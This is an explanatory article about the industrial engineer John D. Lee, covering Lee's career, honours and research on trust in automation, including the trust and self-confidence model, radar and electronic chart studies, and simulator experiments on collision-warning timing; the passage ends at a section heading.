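# John D. Lee: career and research on trust in automation

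## Who is John D. Lee, and what posts has Lee held?

John D. Lee is an industrial engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, and in particular when they trust them. Lee holds the Emerson Electric chair in quality and productivity at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to the university's *John Lee* page, Lee's research has covered uncrewed aircraft, ships, highly automated cars and deep space exploration. Its funders include the US National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, NASA, the federal road safety agency NHTSA, and the carmakers Nissan, Toyota and General Motors.

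### The field and its terms

Human factors engineering is the design of technology and work around what people can perceive, decide and do. An engineer might measure how long drivers take to notice that the car ahead is braking, then time a dashboard warning to suit. Much of the work concerns automation, meaning technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Often a person still oversees the automation and chooses when to take over by hand, a role that engineers call supervisory control. In *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics* (2001), Lee describes how this role grew. Designers at first assigned each function in advance to the person or the machine, according to what each did well, an approach that Lee traces to a 1951 work by Fitts. In later systems either could step in or hand over a function at any moment, so the operator had to keep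 deciding whether to leave the machine alone. Such a machine may also change mode in response to its surroundings or to other equipment. An operator who misses the change can then give a command that suits the previous mode, which researchers call a mode error.

Trust in automation is an attitude, the belief that an automated agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation do the task. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A plant operator may trust an automatic controller and still run the pump by hand because they have more confidence in their own skill, while an overworked colleague may let a controller they doubt run the pump. An observer can see reliance in the position of a switch, but has to ask people about their trust or infer it.

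Drivers can rely on a collision warning system too much or too little. In *Fifty Years of Driving Safety Research* (2008), Lee gives the example of drivers who read e-mail at the wheel because they assume the system will alert them when they need to act. This is misuse, which means relying on automation where it is not good enough. Disuse means rejecting automation where it is good enough, as when a driver tires of a few needless beeps and switches off a system that would have warned of the next stopped car. A driver whose trust matches what the system can do has well-calibrated trust, and will probably keep watching the road and treat the warning as a backup. Researchers call this way of using the system appropriate reliance.

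In the same article, Lee distinguishes driver performance, what a person is able to see and do, from driver behaviour, what they choose to do given their goals and motives. The high-mounted brake light shows why the difference matters. It improved drivers' performance in controlled studies, and manufacturers fitted it to every production car, but it improved road safety less than those studies had led people to expect. A warning system could also fall short of expectations if drivers responded to it by paying less attention.

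### Education and posts

Lee earned a BA in psychology in 1987 and a BS in mechanical engineering in 1988, both at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, and spent time at the University of York in 1985 on a year-abroad programme. Lee then completed a master's in industrial engineering in 1989 and a PhD in mechanical engineering in 1992 at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. For the doctorate, Lee worked with the psychologist Neville Moray to study operators' trust in automation and their confidence in themselves. This mix of subjects is typical of human factors, which requires knowledge of both psychology and engineering. Lee's introductory human factors course at Wisconsin is listed under both industrial engineering and psychology.

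Lee then spent six years in industry at Battelle, a research organisation that works under contract for government and companies. Lee was a research scientist at Battelle's Human Factors Transportation Center, according to the committee biographies in the National Research Council report *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012). Battelle gave Lee awards for research excellence in 1995 and 1997.

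In an interview for *STTG Member Spotlight*, a series from the surface transportation group of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Lee recalls entering industry with "no intention of becoming a professor." The appeal of a university post grew gradually. Lee moved mainly to have a direct effect on people, and also for a degree of freedom that industry could seldom match. Asked about the most enjoyable parts of the job, Lee put working with students on new ideas first.

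Lee's first university post was at the University of Iowa, where Lee was publishing by 2001. Iowa's College of Engineering gave Lee a teaching award and the Donald E. Bently faculty fellowship in 2003. By 2008 Lee was a professor in the Department of Mechanical and Industrial Engineering and director of human factors research at the National Advanced Driving Simulator, a large research simulator at the university. Such simulators let researchers repeatedly put drivers on course for a crash under identical conditions without hurting anyone. While at Iowa, Lee also wrote a 2004 paper with Katrina See on how to design automation that people rely on appropriately.

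Lee moved to Wisconsin in June 2009, according to *Industrial engineering professor provides national expertise on the driver distraction threat* (Knisely, 2009). Lee's main appointment was in industrial and systems engineering, with an affiliate post in civil and environmental engineering to allow work with David Noyce on how signs, signals and other traffic-control devices affect driving. The two planned to use a new driving simulator in the university's Mechanical Engineering Building. A week before Knisely's article appeared that October, Lee spoke in Washington at a meeting on distracted driving attended by representatives of the Obama administration, the Senate and the car industry.

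The Emerson Electric professorship, a senior post named after its donor, a manufacturing company, also dates from 2009. The university first listed it as a professorship in "Total Quality", a term from factory management, and now gives the title as Emerson Electric Quality & Productivity Professor. Lee still held it in 2026 and was teaching the introductory human factors course that spring. A year earlier, Lee had taught a course on the human factors of data science and machine learning, a subject closer to the more recent research on trust in conversational AI.

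### Books, journals and committees

Lee has edited books on driving and on automation more generally. Lee edited *Driver Distraction: Theory, Effects and Mitigation* (CRC Press, 2008) with Michael Regan and Kristie Young near the end of the Iowa years. Lee and Alex Kirlik later edited *The Oxford Handbook of Cognitive Engineering* (Oxford University Press, 2013). Cognitive engineering is the part of human factors that deals with mental work such as monitoring, diagnosis and planning. In *About the Author*, a short biography on a personal site, Lee describes the handbook's focus as human interaction with increasingly autonomous systems.

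Lee also helped edit the American Psychological Association's *APA Handbook of Human Systems Integration*. Human-systems integration means planning for the people who will run and maintain a large system while engineers are still designing it and changes are cheap. Lee's biography in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also lists a handbook on the human factors of automated and connected vehicles.

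Lee co-wrote the textbook *Designing for People* (2017) with Christopher Wickens, Yili Liu and Linda Ng Boyle. Its subtitle, *An Introduction to Human Factors Engineering*, was the main title of an earlier textbook that Lee also co-wrote. The four authors self-published the 2017 book through Amazon's CreateSpace service, which is unusual for an established university text.

Much of Lee's journal work has been for *Human Factors*, the research journal of HFES. In 2004 Lee and the psychologist David Strayer introduced a special section on driver distraction, as mobile phones and in-car computers were giving drivers new distractions. In 2012 Lee and Natasha Merat introduced another, on designing highly automated vehicles with the driver in mind. Lee and William Horrey wrote the preface to a 2020 special issue on vehicle automation, according to the *John D. Lee* page on Neurotree, an online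 family tree of researchers and their students.

In 2012, Lee was an associate editor of both *Human Factors* and *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics*, an engineering journal. Lee also sat that year on the editorial boards of three smaller journals concerned with cognition at work or with modelling human performance.

Lee has also served on committees of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on scientific questions. These include the Committee on Human Factors, a committee on preventing crashes among teenage drivers, and the board that assesses the technical work of the Army Research Laboratory. A similar committee of 16 members, most of them engineers, wrote the 2012 report on automotive electronics. The report was about unintended acceleration, which turned out to be partly a human factors problem, and followed complaints that Toyota cars had sped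 up by themselves.

NHTSA investigated 58 crashes of Toyota Camrys with electronic throttles. It set aside 18, some because the car's event recorder had no usable data and others because the crash did not look like unintended acceleration. Of the remaining 40, it attributed one to a floor mat that had trapped the pedal. It concluded that in the other 39 the driver had most likely pressed the accelerator while trying to brake, and in 29 of those the recorder showed no braking at all. NHTSA's testers found no sign that the Camry's pedal layout made this mistake more likely than other cars' layouts did, though they speculated that the two pedals in one model felt similar enough underfoot to be harder to tell apart. The committee backed NHTSA's plan to study pedal design and asked for broader human factors research with the car industry to follow.

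Ten years later Lee served on the committee that produced *Human-AI Teaming*. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, chaired the committee, and its members included Erin Chiou of Arizona State University, a former doctoral student of Lee's at Wisconsin.

### Honours

The Jerome H. Ely award goes to the outstanding paper in each volume of *Human Factors*. HFES's *Award Recipients* page lists Lee, Daniel McGehee, Timothy Brown and Michelle Reyes as the 2003 winners, for the 2002 volume, which is why some biographies date the prize to 2002. Their paper tested how the timing of a collision warning affects distracted drivers who are about to hit the car in front. In September 2007, Lee counted citations to driving articles from the journal's previous 26 years, and the paper was one of only 11 with more than three citations a year. An earlier paper by Lee and other colleagues,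 on the distraction that speech-based e-mail causes, ranked higher on the same list. Lee's 2004 paper with See did not win the Ely award, which went to Marcus Watson and Penelope Sanderson for that volume.

HFES elected Lee a Fellow in 2011. The society awards fellowship, which it calls its highest recognition, for outstanding achievement and for service to the society (HFES, 2025). After the executive council reviews a candidate, the existing fellows vote.

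Three years later, Lee won the Paul M. Fitts Education Award, which HFES gives for outstanding contributions to educating and training human factors specialists. Two of Lee's co-authors on *Designing for People* have also won it, Wickens in 1985 and Boyle in 2019. Lee's students have also won awards. Anthony McDonald won the society's prize for the best student paper in 2012, while a doctoral student at Wisconsin. Birsen Donmez, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Iowa in 2007 on reducing driver distraction, shared the Ely award in 2023. Chiou and four other co-authors shared a 2015 prize with Lee for the best article in *Ergonomics in Design*, the society's magazine for practitioners.

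In 2022, Lee received the Byron Bird Award for Excellence in a Research Publication from Wisconsin's College of Engineering. Like the Ely award, it is a prize for published research, but the college that gives it covers every branch of engineering at the university.

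## How did Lee come to study trust in automation?

Lee came to the subject as a graduate student of Neville Moray, who moved to the University of Illinois in 1988, the year Lee finished at Lehigh. Moray had already worked on trust with Bonnie Muir, and Lee's doctoral experiments used the same kind of simulated factory as Muir's. Lee does not explain the choice of topic in the abstract of the dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), or in the memories of Moray that Lee shared for a University of Toronto obituary (2018).

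### Sheridan, Moray and Muir

People rely more on colleagues they trust. Thomas Sheridan, who worked on human-machine systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in 1975 that trust might affect people's use of automation in the same way, and repeated the argument with Hennessy in 1984. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See cite both works as the origin of the idea.

Moray came to it less directly. For about 20 years, Moray was an experimental psychologist who studied the "cocktail party problem", which is how a listener follows one voice in a noisy room. A 1959 paper by Moray showed that usually only their own name broke listeners' concentration. In a *Fellow Profile* for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Moray recalls meeting engineers who worked on human-machine systems during a sabbatical at MIT in 1968. A later year there with Sheridan led to work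 on the nuclear industry. Moray then taught industrial engineering at the University of Toronto from 1981 until moving to Illinois.

In the same profile, Moray calls trust between humans and automation "an area of research that I initiated." Sheridan had published the idea first, and Lee and See also list a 1973 laboratory study by Halprin, Johnson and Thornburry. Moray has a better claim to have started the long series of experiments, beginning with Muir's, in which operators rated their trust while they ran a plant.

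Lee remembers Moray as curious and passionate about interesting work. "He had fun doing research, and that has really stuck with me," Lee told the University of Toronto, adding that researchers can lose sight of this when they worry about publications and grants. Moray thought launching graduate students' careers was a more important contribution than any research finding.

Muir began by combining two theories of trust between people, which Jieun Lee (2020) describes in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Barber had defined trust as a set of expectations, including that the other party is competent and will act responsibly. Rempel and colleagues had proposed that trust between partners grows in stages. For a machine, the first stage is predictability, when the operator sees that it behaves consistently. The second is dependability, when the operator feels able to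 count on the machine as a whole. The last is faith that it will cope with new situations.

Muir and Moray tested these ideas on a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Raw milk flowed from a vat through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius went on to the output vat, cooler milk recirculated, and hotter milk burned and was wasted. The operator tried to pasteurize as much milk as possible, and could type in the pump's rate or leave the pump on automatic.

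In two experiments, Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust in the automation mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. Operators used the automation they trusted and checked it less often.

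Faith best predicted overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the stages Muir had proposed. Muir and Moray did not publish these results until 1996, after Lee's later experiments had appeared in print.

Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) did not find this order either in their replication, *Revisiting human-machine trust*. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, and their participants used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the original operators. The first author is Jieun Lee, then at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, not John D. Lee. For the full replication in the thesis, Jieun Lee recruited 12 male students and used a reprogrammed version of the plant. With so few participants, and three decades of new technology between the studies, it is hard to tell whether the first result was a fluke or people now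 approach machines differently. The replication examined how trust develops and did not test the model of trust and self-confidence that John D. Lee built with Moray.

### The four dissertation experiments

Lee's simulated plant had two pumps and a heater, and the operator could set each of the three to automatic or manual control, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). An operator who distrusted one pump could run it by hand without changing the other two controls. Gao and Lee (2006) note in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* that the simulation also included time lags and feedback loops like those in real plants.

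A faulty pump did not deliver the rate the operator had asked for. The error varied randomly around an average, which Lee set at 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. These details come from Raeth and Reising (1998), *Building the LeM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed. The inexperienced operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers from 1 to 10. They also rated their confidence in their own manual control. The data came at six-minute intervals.

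The first experiment compared brief faults with continuous ones, and Lee found that both affected trust for several trials. Lewis, Sycara and Walker report in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that when faults were continuous, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered even though the faults had not stopped. Small faults had little effect, but trust fell further after large ones and took longer to return. Trust did not recover fully even after the pump worked properly again.

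In a 1992 article in the journal *Ergonomics*, Lee and Moray used time-series analysis to describe these changes. This is a set of statistical methods for measurements taken in sequence, where each value may depend on earlier ones. With its constants multiplied out, the equation that Raeth and Reising reproduce from the article is:

Trust(t) = 0.570 Trust(t−1) − 0.740 Fault(t) + 0.296 Fault(t−1) + 0.062 Performance(t) − 0.013 Performance(t−1)

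Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before. Fault is coded from 1 to 4 by size, and performance is a percentage of the best the system could achieve. The largest fault immediately lowers trust by about 3 points (0.740 × 4 = 2.96). If the fault continues and performance stays the same, the loss grows to about 3.5 points on the second trial and 4.1 by the sixth. If the fault lasts for only one trial, about half a point of the loss remains on the next. Trust could recover during a continuing fault, and the performance terms suggest one reason. Operators may have learned to keep production up despite the fault.

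Lee and Moray went back only one trial because, as Moray later told Raeth and Reising, adding earlier trials did not improve the fit.

Trust in the automation did not explain everything the operators did. In a 1992 conference paper, *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray report that very few operators switched to automatic control when a disturbance affected manual control. Most carried on by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual, however, when a fault made automatic control impossible. An explanation of their choices had to include how they felt about their own skill, and in the *Ergonomics* article Lee and Moray proposed that operators weigh trust against self-confidence.

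The second experiment tested this proposal. Lee found that trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work between themselves and the controllers, once the analysis allowed for each person's bias towards manual or automatic control. The third experiment gave the same result with different faults, and showed that the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. This suggests that the biases reflected something real about each person.

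In the fourth experiment, Lee examined which information operators used to run the plant. They checked the automation more often when they did not trust it, which agrees with Muir and Moray's result. Lee also calculated how likely operators were to look at one item of information immediately after another, for each pair of items. Some of these checking patterns were associated with poor performance.

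### The model of trust and self-confidence

Lee and Moray published the model in 1994, in an article with the same title as the dissertation. In the notation of Raeth and Reising, slightly tidied, the equation is:

Auto(t) = φ₁ Auto(t−1) + A₁ [T(t) − SC(t)] + A₂ B + A₃ a(t)

Auto(t) is the operator's use of automatic control in the current trial, as a percentage, and Auto(t−1) is that percentage for the previous trial. T is trust in the automatic controller and SC is self-confidence in manual control, both as percentages. B is the operator's individual bias, meaning their general acceptance of automation. The last term, a(t), covers random influences. The weights φ₁, A₁, A₂ and A₃ set how much each part counts.

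The first term represents inertia, people's tendency to keep using whatever they used last. The second raises the use of automation when trust is greater than self-confidence and lowers it when self-confidence is greater. The third shifts the result up or down for people who generally like or dislike automation.

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms work together. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for earlier use, 0.4 for trust minus self-confidence and 0.1 for bias, with no random influences. An operator with a bias score of 50 ran a pump on automatic for 80% of the last trial. The pump then develops a fault, and the operator's trust falls to 40 while self-confidence stands at 70. Predicted use in this trial is 0.5 × 80 + 0.4 × (40 − 70) + 0.1 × 50 = 33%. If both ratings stay the same, it falls to 9.5% in the next trial. If someone then repairs the pump and trust recovers to 70,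 equal to self-confidence, predicted use in the following trial is still only 9.75%, because the operator has got used to running the pump by hand.

Real operators changed more abruptly than this. Gao and Lee note that operators seldom used automatic control for only part of a trial. An S-shaped curve therefore fits their behaviour better than a straight line. Use of automatic control stays near zero while self-confidence is well above trust, rises steeply where the two are close, and then levels off near 100%.

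Lee found that the model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used each of the three controllers. Variance measures how much the use of a controller differed from one observation to the next, and a perfect fit would account for all of it. These figures are high for human behaviour, but they describe the whole model. Some of the fit comes from inertia, because an operator's use of a controller on the last trial is a good guide to their use on this one whatever they feel, and some comes from the bias term, which gives each person their own starting point. Trust and self-confidence alone must therefore explain a smaller share of the variance.

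The figures also do not show that trust caused the operators' choices. Lee decided when faults occurred, so the experiments are good evidence that faults change both trust and the use of automation. But trust was only a rating that operators gave. A visible fault might have made them switch to manual control and, separately, give a lower rating. They might also have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just done. The third experiment makes it less likely that the model fitted one set of data by chance, but it does not rule out either explanation. Gao and Lee later described such time-series models as primarily statistical models fitted to data, and wanted a model with a firmer basis in the psychology of decisions.

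### How far the results apply

Lewis and colleagues point out a further weakness in the ratings. Most researchers since Muir and Moray have written their own short trust questionnaires for each study and have seldom tested them as rigorously as questionnaires about trust between people. Two people who circle the same number may mean different things by it. Some critics go further and call trust in automation a "folk model", an everyday idea that no experiment could prove wrong.

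Later experiments gave mixed support to the rule that people choose automation when trust exceeds self-confidence. Lewis and colleagues describe one in which only the difference between trust and self-confidence predicted reliance on automation. In another, the automation had more authority to act by itself, and the rule did not hold. Trust there depended on how the system behaved, such as whether it gave false diagnoses, while self-confidence depended on the operators' traits and experiences, such as whether they had been responsible for accidents. The rule may apply better to a plant where the operator freely chooses between two ways of doing the same job than to a system that makes more of the decisions itself.

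The simulated dairy also involved no danger, which mattered to Raeth and Reising, who wanted to predict how much work a fighter pilot would hand over to a computer during an attack. Drawing on experiments by Victor Riley, they added a measure of danger to the trust model and assumed that a pilot's self-confidence falls as danger rises. They tested the model in computer simulations, without pilots. The simulated mission advanced in 12-second steps, and Lee pointed out that the original equation was based on six-minute intervals.

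They also had to extend the fault scale, because Lee's largest fault was a 35% error and aircraft systems can fail completely. They added a fifth code for a 100% error. Lee recommended 45% instead, as a more likely extrapolation from the original data, but they kept 100% so that the model could represent a total failure.

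## What did Lee work on in industry and at the University of Iowa?

In industry, Lee studied how mariners use electronic navigation aids. At Iowa, Lee studied drivers and collision warnings, and also extended the work on trust beyond factory controllers in a 2001 paper on swarms of software agents and the 2004 review with Katrina See.

### Ships' radar and electronic charts

Lee did the maritime research with Thomas Sanquist, a colleague at Battelle in Seattle. In 1993 they compiled an annotated bibliography, *Human Factors Plan for Maritime Safety*, for the US Coast Guard. As Sanquist, Lee and Rothblum explain in *Cognitive Analysis of Navigation Tasks*, automation was changing mariners' jobs and sometimes left one person with tasks that two or more had shared. Licensing requirements needed to reflect these changes, but the Coast Guard had no systematic way of updating them.

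In *Augmenting the Operator Function Model with Cognitive Operations*, Lee and Sanquist (2000) presented a method for comparing a job with and without new equipment. They watched crews at work on ships, interviewed navigators and instructors, and read training manuals. They then drew the job as a network of activities and the events that trigger them. For example, sighting another ship triggers a judgement about whether it is a threat. For each activity, they listed the mental tasks involved, using a standard vocabulary of 25 tasks such as "compute" and "interpret".

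Some advanced radars drew a safety zone around each nearby ship. Instructors who ran training simulators had noticed that these zones misled mariners when another ship approached on a collision course close to land. The display made a left turn look best, because it led away from both the land and the other ship. International navigation rules require a right turn in that situation, so the other crew would probably turn right, which put the two ships back on a collision course. These exercises often ended in a collision or a near miss, while mariners with ordinary radar seldom made the mistake. The safety zones accounted for each ship's speed and direction but not for the rules, which were a better guide to what the other crew would do next.

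Lee and Sanquist also sorted 40 practice questions for the radar operator's certificate. Thirty tested calculations that the new radar did automatically. Only ten required interpretation, such as applying the rules of navigation, even though the new radar made that skill more important.

Electronic charts caused a different problem by making a doubtful position harder to notice. With a paper chart, the navigator takes bearings on two or three landmarks and draws a line for each. If the lines cross at a very narrow angle, anyone looking at the chart can see that the position is doubtful. The navigator also compares the position with an estimate from the ship's earlier speed and heading. The electronic charts of the time plotted a position from GPS satellites instead. If the signal failed, a short alarm sounded and the system switched to estimates based only on speed and heading. When this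 happened on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the chart showed the ship exactly on course, and the crew did not notice the change for over 24 hours, until the ship ran aground.

In Lee's doctoral experiments, a faulty pump visibly delivered the wrong rate, and operators' trust fell. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew saw a normal display and had little reason to trust it less. The maritime research therefore added the question of whether people can see that the automation has failed, which had not come up in the simulated dairy. Its evidence was less exact, because the radar finding came from instructors' observations without a controlled comparison, and an analysis of tasks can identify a possible error without showing how often mariners make it.

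### Collision warnings for distracted drivers

Lee's driving research at Iowa relied on simulators. The best equipped was the National Advanced Driving Simulator, where Lee was director of human factors research by 2008. NHTSA's *Driver Simulation* page describes it as a real vehicle cab inside a dome that moves and tilts in every direction. The driver sees the road ahead and in the mirrors, hears traffic and the road surface, and feels realistic resistance in the steering wheel and pedals. The simulator cannot reproduce the danger of a crash. NHTSA still considers a real vehicle on a real road the most valid setting for research when the risk is acceptable.

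Lee's best-known driving experiment used a different machine, the Iowa Driving Simulator, which had a 1993 Saturn saloon on a moving base and a 190-degree view ahead. Lee was first author, with Daniel McGehee, Timothy Brown and Michelle Reyes as co-authors. Their full report to NHTSA is *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions* (2002). The article that won the Ely award, *Collision Warning Timing, Driver Distraction, and Driver Response to Imminent Rear-End Collisions* (2002), covers two of the report's three experiments.

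For the main experiment, Lee and colleagues recruited 120 drivers aged 25 to 55, half of them women. They told the drivers the purpose was to judge how realistic the simulator felt. Each driver made two drives, one ending at 35 miles per hour on a rural road and the other at 55 on a freeway. Occasionally, a recorded voice asked the driver to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit four appeared in a rapidly changing display. Once in each drive, pressing the button also made the car in front brake to a stop. Other traffic made it hard to steer around that car.

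A third of the drivers had no warning system. The others heard a tone and saw an icon of one car hitting another, and the researchers varied the timing. The system timed its warning so that a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked steadily would be left with a gap of two metres. The early version allowed for gentle braking, at 0.40 times the acceleration of gravity, so its warning had to come sooner, on average about 0.15 seconds after the car in front began to brake. The late version was based on hard braking, at 0.75 times gravity, and its warning came after 1.34 seconds on average.

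| Measure | No warning | Late warning | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations that ended in a collision | 45.5% | 22.5% | 8.8% |
| Average impact speed, counting no collision as zero | 4.74 m/s | 1.68 m/s | 0.88 m/s |
| Time from lead car braking to accelerator release | 2.21 s | 2.10 s | 1.35 s |
| Time from first to hardest braking | 1.42 s | 1.74 s | 1.91 s |

The early warning reduced collisions by about 81% and the late warning by half. Drivers who received the early warning released the accelerator sooner, but they did not move their foot to the brake faster or brake harder. They could brake more gradually, which might also make the car behind less likely to hit them.

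The late warning halved collisions but hardly changed the average time drivers took to release the accelerator. It probably helped the drivers who would otherwise have noticed the danger last. In one group of very late responses, drivers took about three seconds to release the accelerator. Of these responses, 24 came from drivers with no warning, seven from drivers with the late warning and three from drivers with the early one.

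Lee and colleagues also report that the early warning reduced collision severity by 96.5%, assuming severity is proportional to impact energy. This figure matches the result of squaring the average speeds in the table, which count each avoided collision as zero. Dividing those averages by the collision rates gives an impact speed of about 10 metres per second with both the early warning and no warning. The early warning seems to have prevented most crashes without making the remaining few much gentler, so 96.5% probably overstates the reduction in energy.

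Some drivers responded poorly even though the warnings were always correct. Lee and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have misunderstood or distrusted the warning, but the experiment did not measure trust. In the two least successful groups of responses, 46 of the 88 responses followed a warning, and 36 of those warnings were late. Many of these drivers may simply have had too little time to respond.

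A second experiment added 20 drivers who did not have the counting task. The early warning helped them too: their estimated collision rate was 14.2% without it and 0.7% with it. In a third experiment, with 40 more drivers, making the tone 10 decibels louder or quieter had no systematic effect. This supports the view that the warning mainly returns a driver's attention to the road.

These results are weak evidence of how drivers would respond to the system over months of ordinary driving. Drivers used it for about 30 minutes, met far more emergencies than they would on real roads, and heard no false alarms. A system that warns early will probably also sound when there is no need, and drivers may then learn to ignore it. Drivers also learned from the experiment, colliding in 38.3% of first emergencies but only 12.5% of second ones. Longer use could still help. In a 2008 review of driving research,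 Lee cites an experiment by Ben-Yaacov and colleagues in which drivers kept longer distances from the car ahead for at least six months after briefly using a warning system.

Lee, Linda Ng Boyle and Birsen Donmez also studied systems that monitor both the driver and the road. In the same review, Lee suggests that the most effective technology may be the kind that detects unsafe behaviour and helps drivers return their attention to the road. Such technology might change behaviour even more if parents, insurers or the police could see the record.

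### The 2004 review with Katrina See

Lee and See wanted to explain why studies of trust in automation seemed to conflict. Part of the reason was that some researchers used "trust" to mean an expectation, others a willingness to take a risk, and others the act of relying on someone. Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. They placed trust at the attitude stage and reliance at the behaviour stage. A researcher who defined trust as behaviour would wrongly record distrust when a pilot had no time to switch on the autopilot.

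Lee and See then grouped the reasons for trust under three headings taken from Lee's 1992 work with Moray. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has worked. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. A driver might trust a cruise control because it has always kept its distance, because they understand how its radar works, or because they have read in the manual that it is for motorways.

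These headings also explain a puzzling result from Muir and Moray, that faith mattered most at first instead of last. The operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it perform. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available and does not have to develop in a fixed order.

Much of their evidence came from research on trust between people, and they warn against applying it too directly to machines, which have no intentions of their own but reflect those of their designers. In an experiment they describe, Lewandowsky and colleagues let operators of a simulated pasteurization plant hand over a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another person. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over when operators thought they were dealing with a machine.

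### When trust matches the automation

Lee and See used calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well people's trust fits what automation can do. Calibration is whether people trust the automation as much as its capability warrants. Resolution is how much trust changes when that capability changes. Specificity is whether trust depends on the particular function in use (functional specificity) and on current conditions (temporal specificity).

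Suppose a driving aid handles 98% of situations correctly on motorways but only 60% on rural roads. Three drivers rate their trust in it from 0 to 100, and for simplicity the ideal rating equals the percentage of situations handled correctly.

- Ana gives it 90 everywhere. Four-fifths of the situations Ana meets are on motorways, so this is close to the aid's overall record of 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 60 = 90.4%. But it is 30 points too high on rural roads. Ana's trust has low temporal specificity, because it does not change on leaving the motorway.
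- Ben gives it 81 on motorways and 75 on rural roads. The aid's capability falls by 38 points and Ben's trust by only six, which is low resolution.
- Cara gives it 68 on motorways and 30 on rural roads. Cara's trust falls by the full 38 points, so its resolution is good, but it is 30 points too low on both. This is poor calibration.

Functional specificity matters if the aid has separate parts. If it steers badly on rural roads but controls speed well, a driver who trusts each function separately will take over the steering and leave the speed control on.

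Trust also affects what drivers learn about automation. Cara may drive by hand even on motorways, so she doesn't see how well the aid works there. Ana uses it everywhere and, after many successful motorway trips, may check it less and miss some of its mistakes. Lee and See describe this as a feedback loop, in which people learn about automation by relying on it. Two people who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore end up with one always using the automation and the other never using it. The loop may also explain why trust did not fully recover in Lee's first doctoral experiment after the pump worked properly again, because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer watch the automatic controller. A collision warning is easier to judge because drivers can notice whether it sounds at the right time while they do the braking themselves.

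Lee and See's main advice to designers was to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They recommended showing people how the automation has performed in different situations, explaining its purpose, and revealing intermediate steps in its calculations. In the example, the dashboard could warn Ana as she leaves the motorway that the aid works less well on rural roads. Training should cover the same limits. Designers should be careful with human-like speech, which can make people expect too much. A simpler system may sometimes be better, if people can understand it well enough to know when to take over.

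Bobbie Seppelt and Lee tested a display of this kind in *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (2007). Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car in front, but its braking is limited and its sensors can fail. Their display continuously showed drivers how well the system was working, whereas a collision warning gives drivers information only once a crash is close. In a simulator, drivers with the display relied on the system more appropriately and were more willing to switch it off before it reached its limits.

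The 2004 framework identifies what affects trust and reliance but does not weight each influence, so it is less useful for predicting exactly how much people will trust a system. Lee and See reported studies in which trust dropped sharply once reliability fell below 90%, 70% or 60%, depending on the system, and concluded that no single threshold exists. A small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one, because operators can learn to work around a constant error. Lee and See called their design guidance tentative and noted that very little research had examined how culture or teamwork affects trust in automation.

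### Supervising swarms of agents

In the 2001 paper *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics*, Lee considered automation consisting of hundreds of simple agents, such as small robots exploring a planet or programs searching the internet. Researchers had so far studied people controlling two to ten agents. Lee expected larger groups to be more adaptable and less likely to fail completely, but also harder to understand, because the group's behaviour emerges from many interactions and is hard to predict from the rules of a single agent.

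An ant that finds food leaves a trail, others follow and strengthen it, and soon much of the colony is using the same route. Some random wandering lets ants discover other sources. If the trail forms quickly, the colony starts collecting food sooner but searches less thoroughly. The colony could therefore settle on a poor source even if every ant followed its rule correctly.

A person supervising a swarm of robots would face the same difficulty. The supervisor might check individual robots and not notice that the group was neglecting half the search area, or watch only the group and miss a fault in one robot. The supervisor might also have to control the swarm indirectly, by adjusting how strongly the robots follow one another or how much they wander. Lee thought that the division of work between person and machine would change as the swarm adapted, so designers could not settle it in advance.

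Lee expected trust to matter here because supervisors would have to decide when to intervene without fully understanding what the swarm was doing. They might leave a failing swarm alone if they trusted it too much, or interfere with a working one if they trusted it too little. They would need well-calibrated trust in both the individual agents and the group. A supervisor might reasonably trust every robot to avoid obstacles but not the swarm to search the whole area.

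Lee's evidence for this came from earlier studies of people using ordinary automation, including Lee's own work with Moray, rather than from experiments with swarms. Lee also drew on gambling experiments in which healthy people's skin responded before a risky choice, even before they could say that the choice was risky. Lee suggested that a similar response might show whether a supervisor sensed that relying on the swarm had become dangerous, but the paper did not test this.

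## How has Lee's research changed at Wisconsin–Madison?

At Wisconsin, Lee has moved from studying one person with one machine towards studying people and machines that affect one another. He began in 2009 with cars that monitor their drivers. He later extended his work to pedestrians and public opinion, and then to AI systems that people talk to or treat as teammates.

### Detecting distracted and drunk drivers

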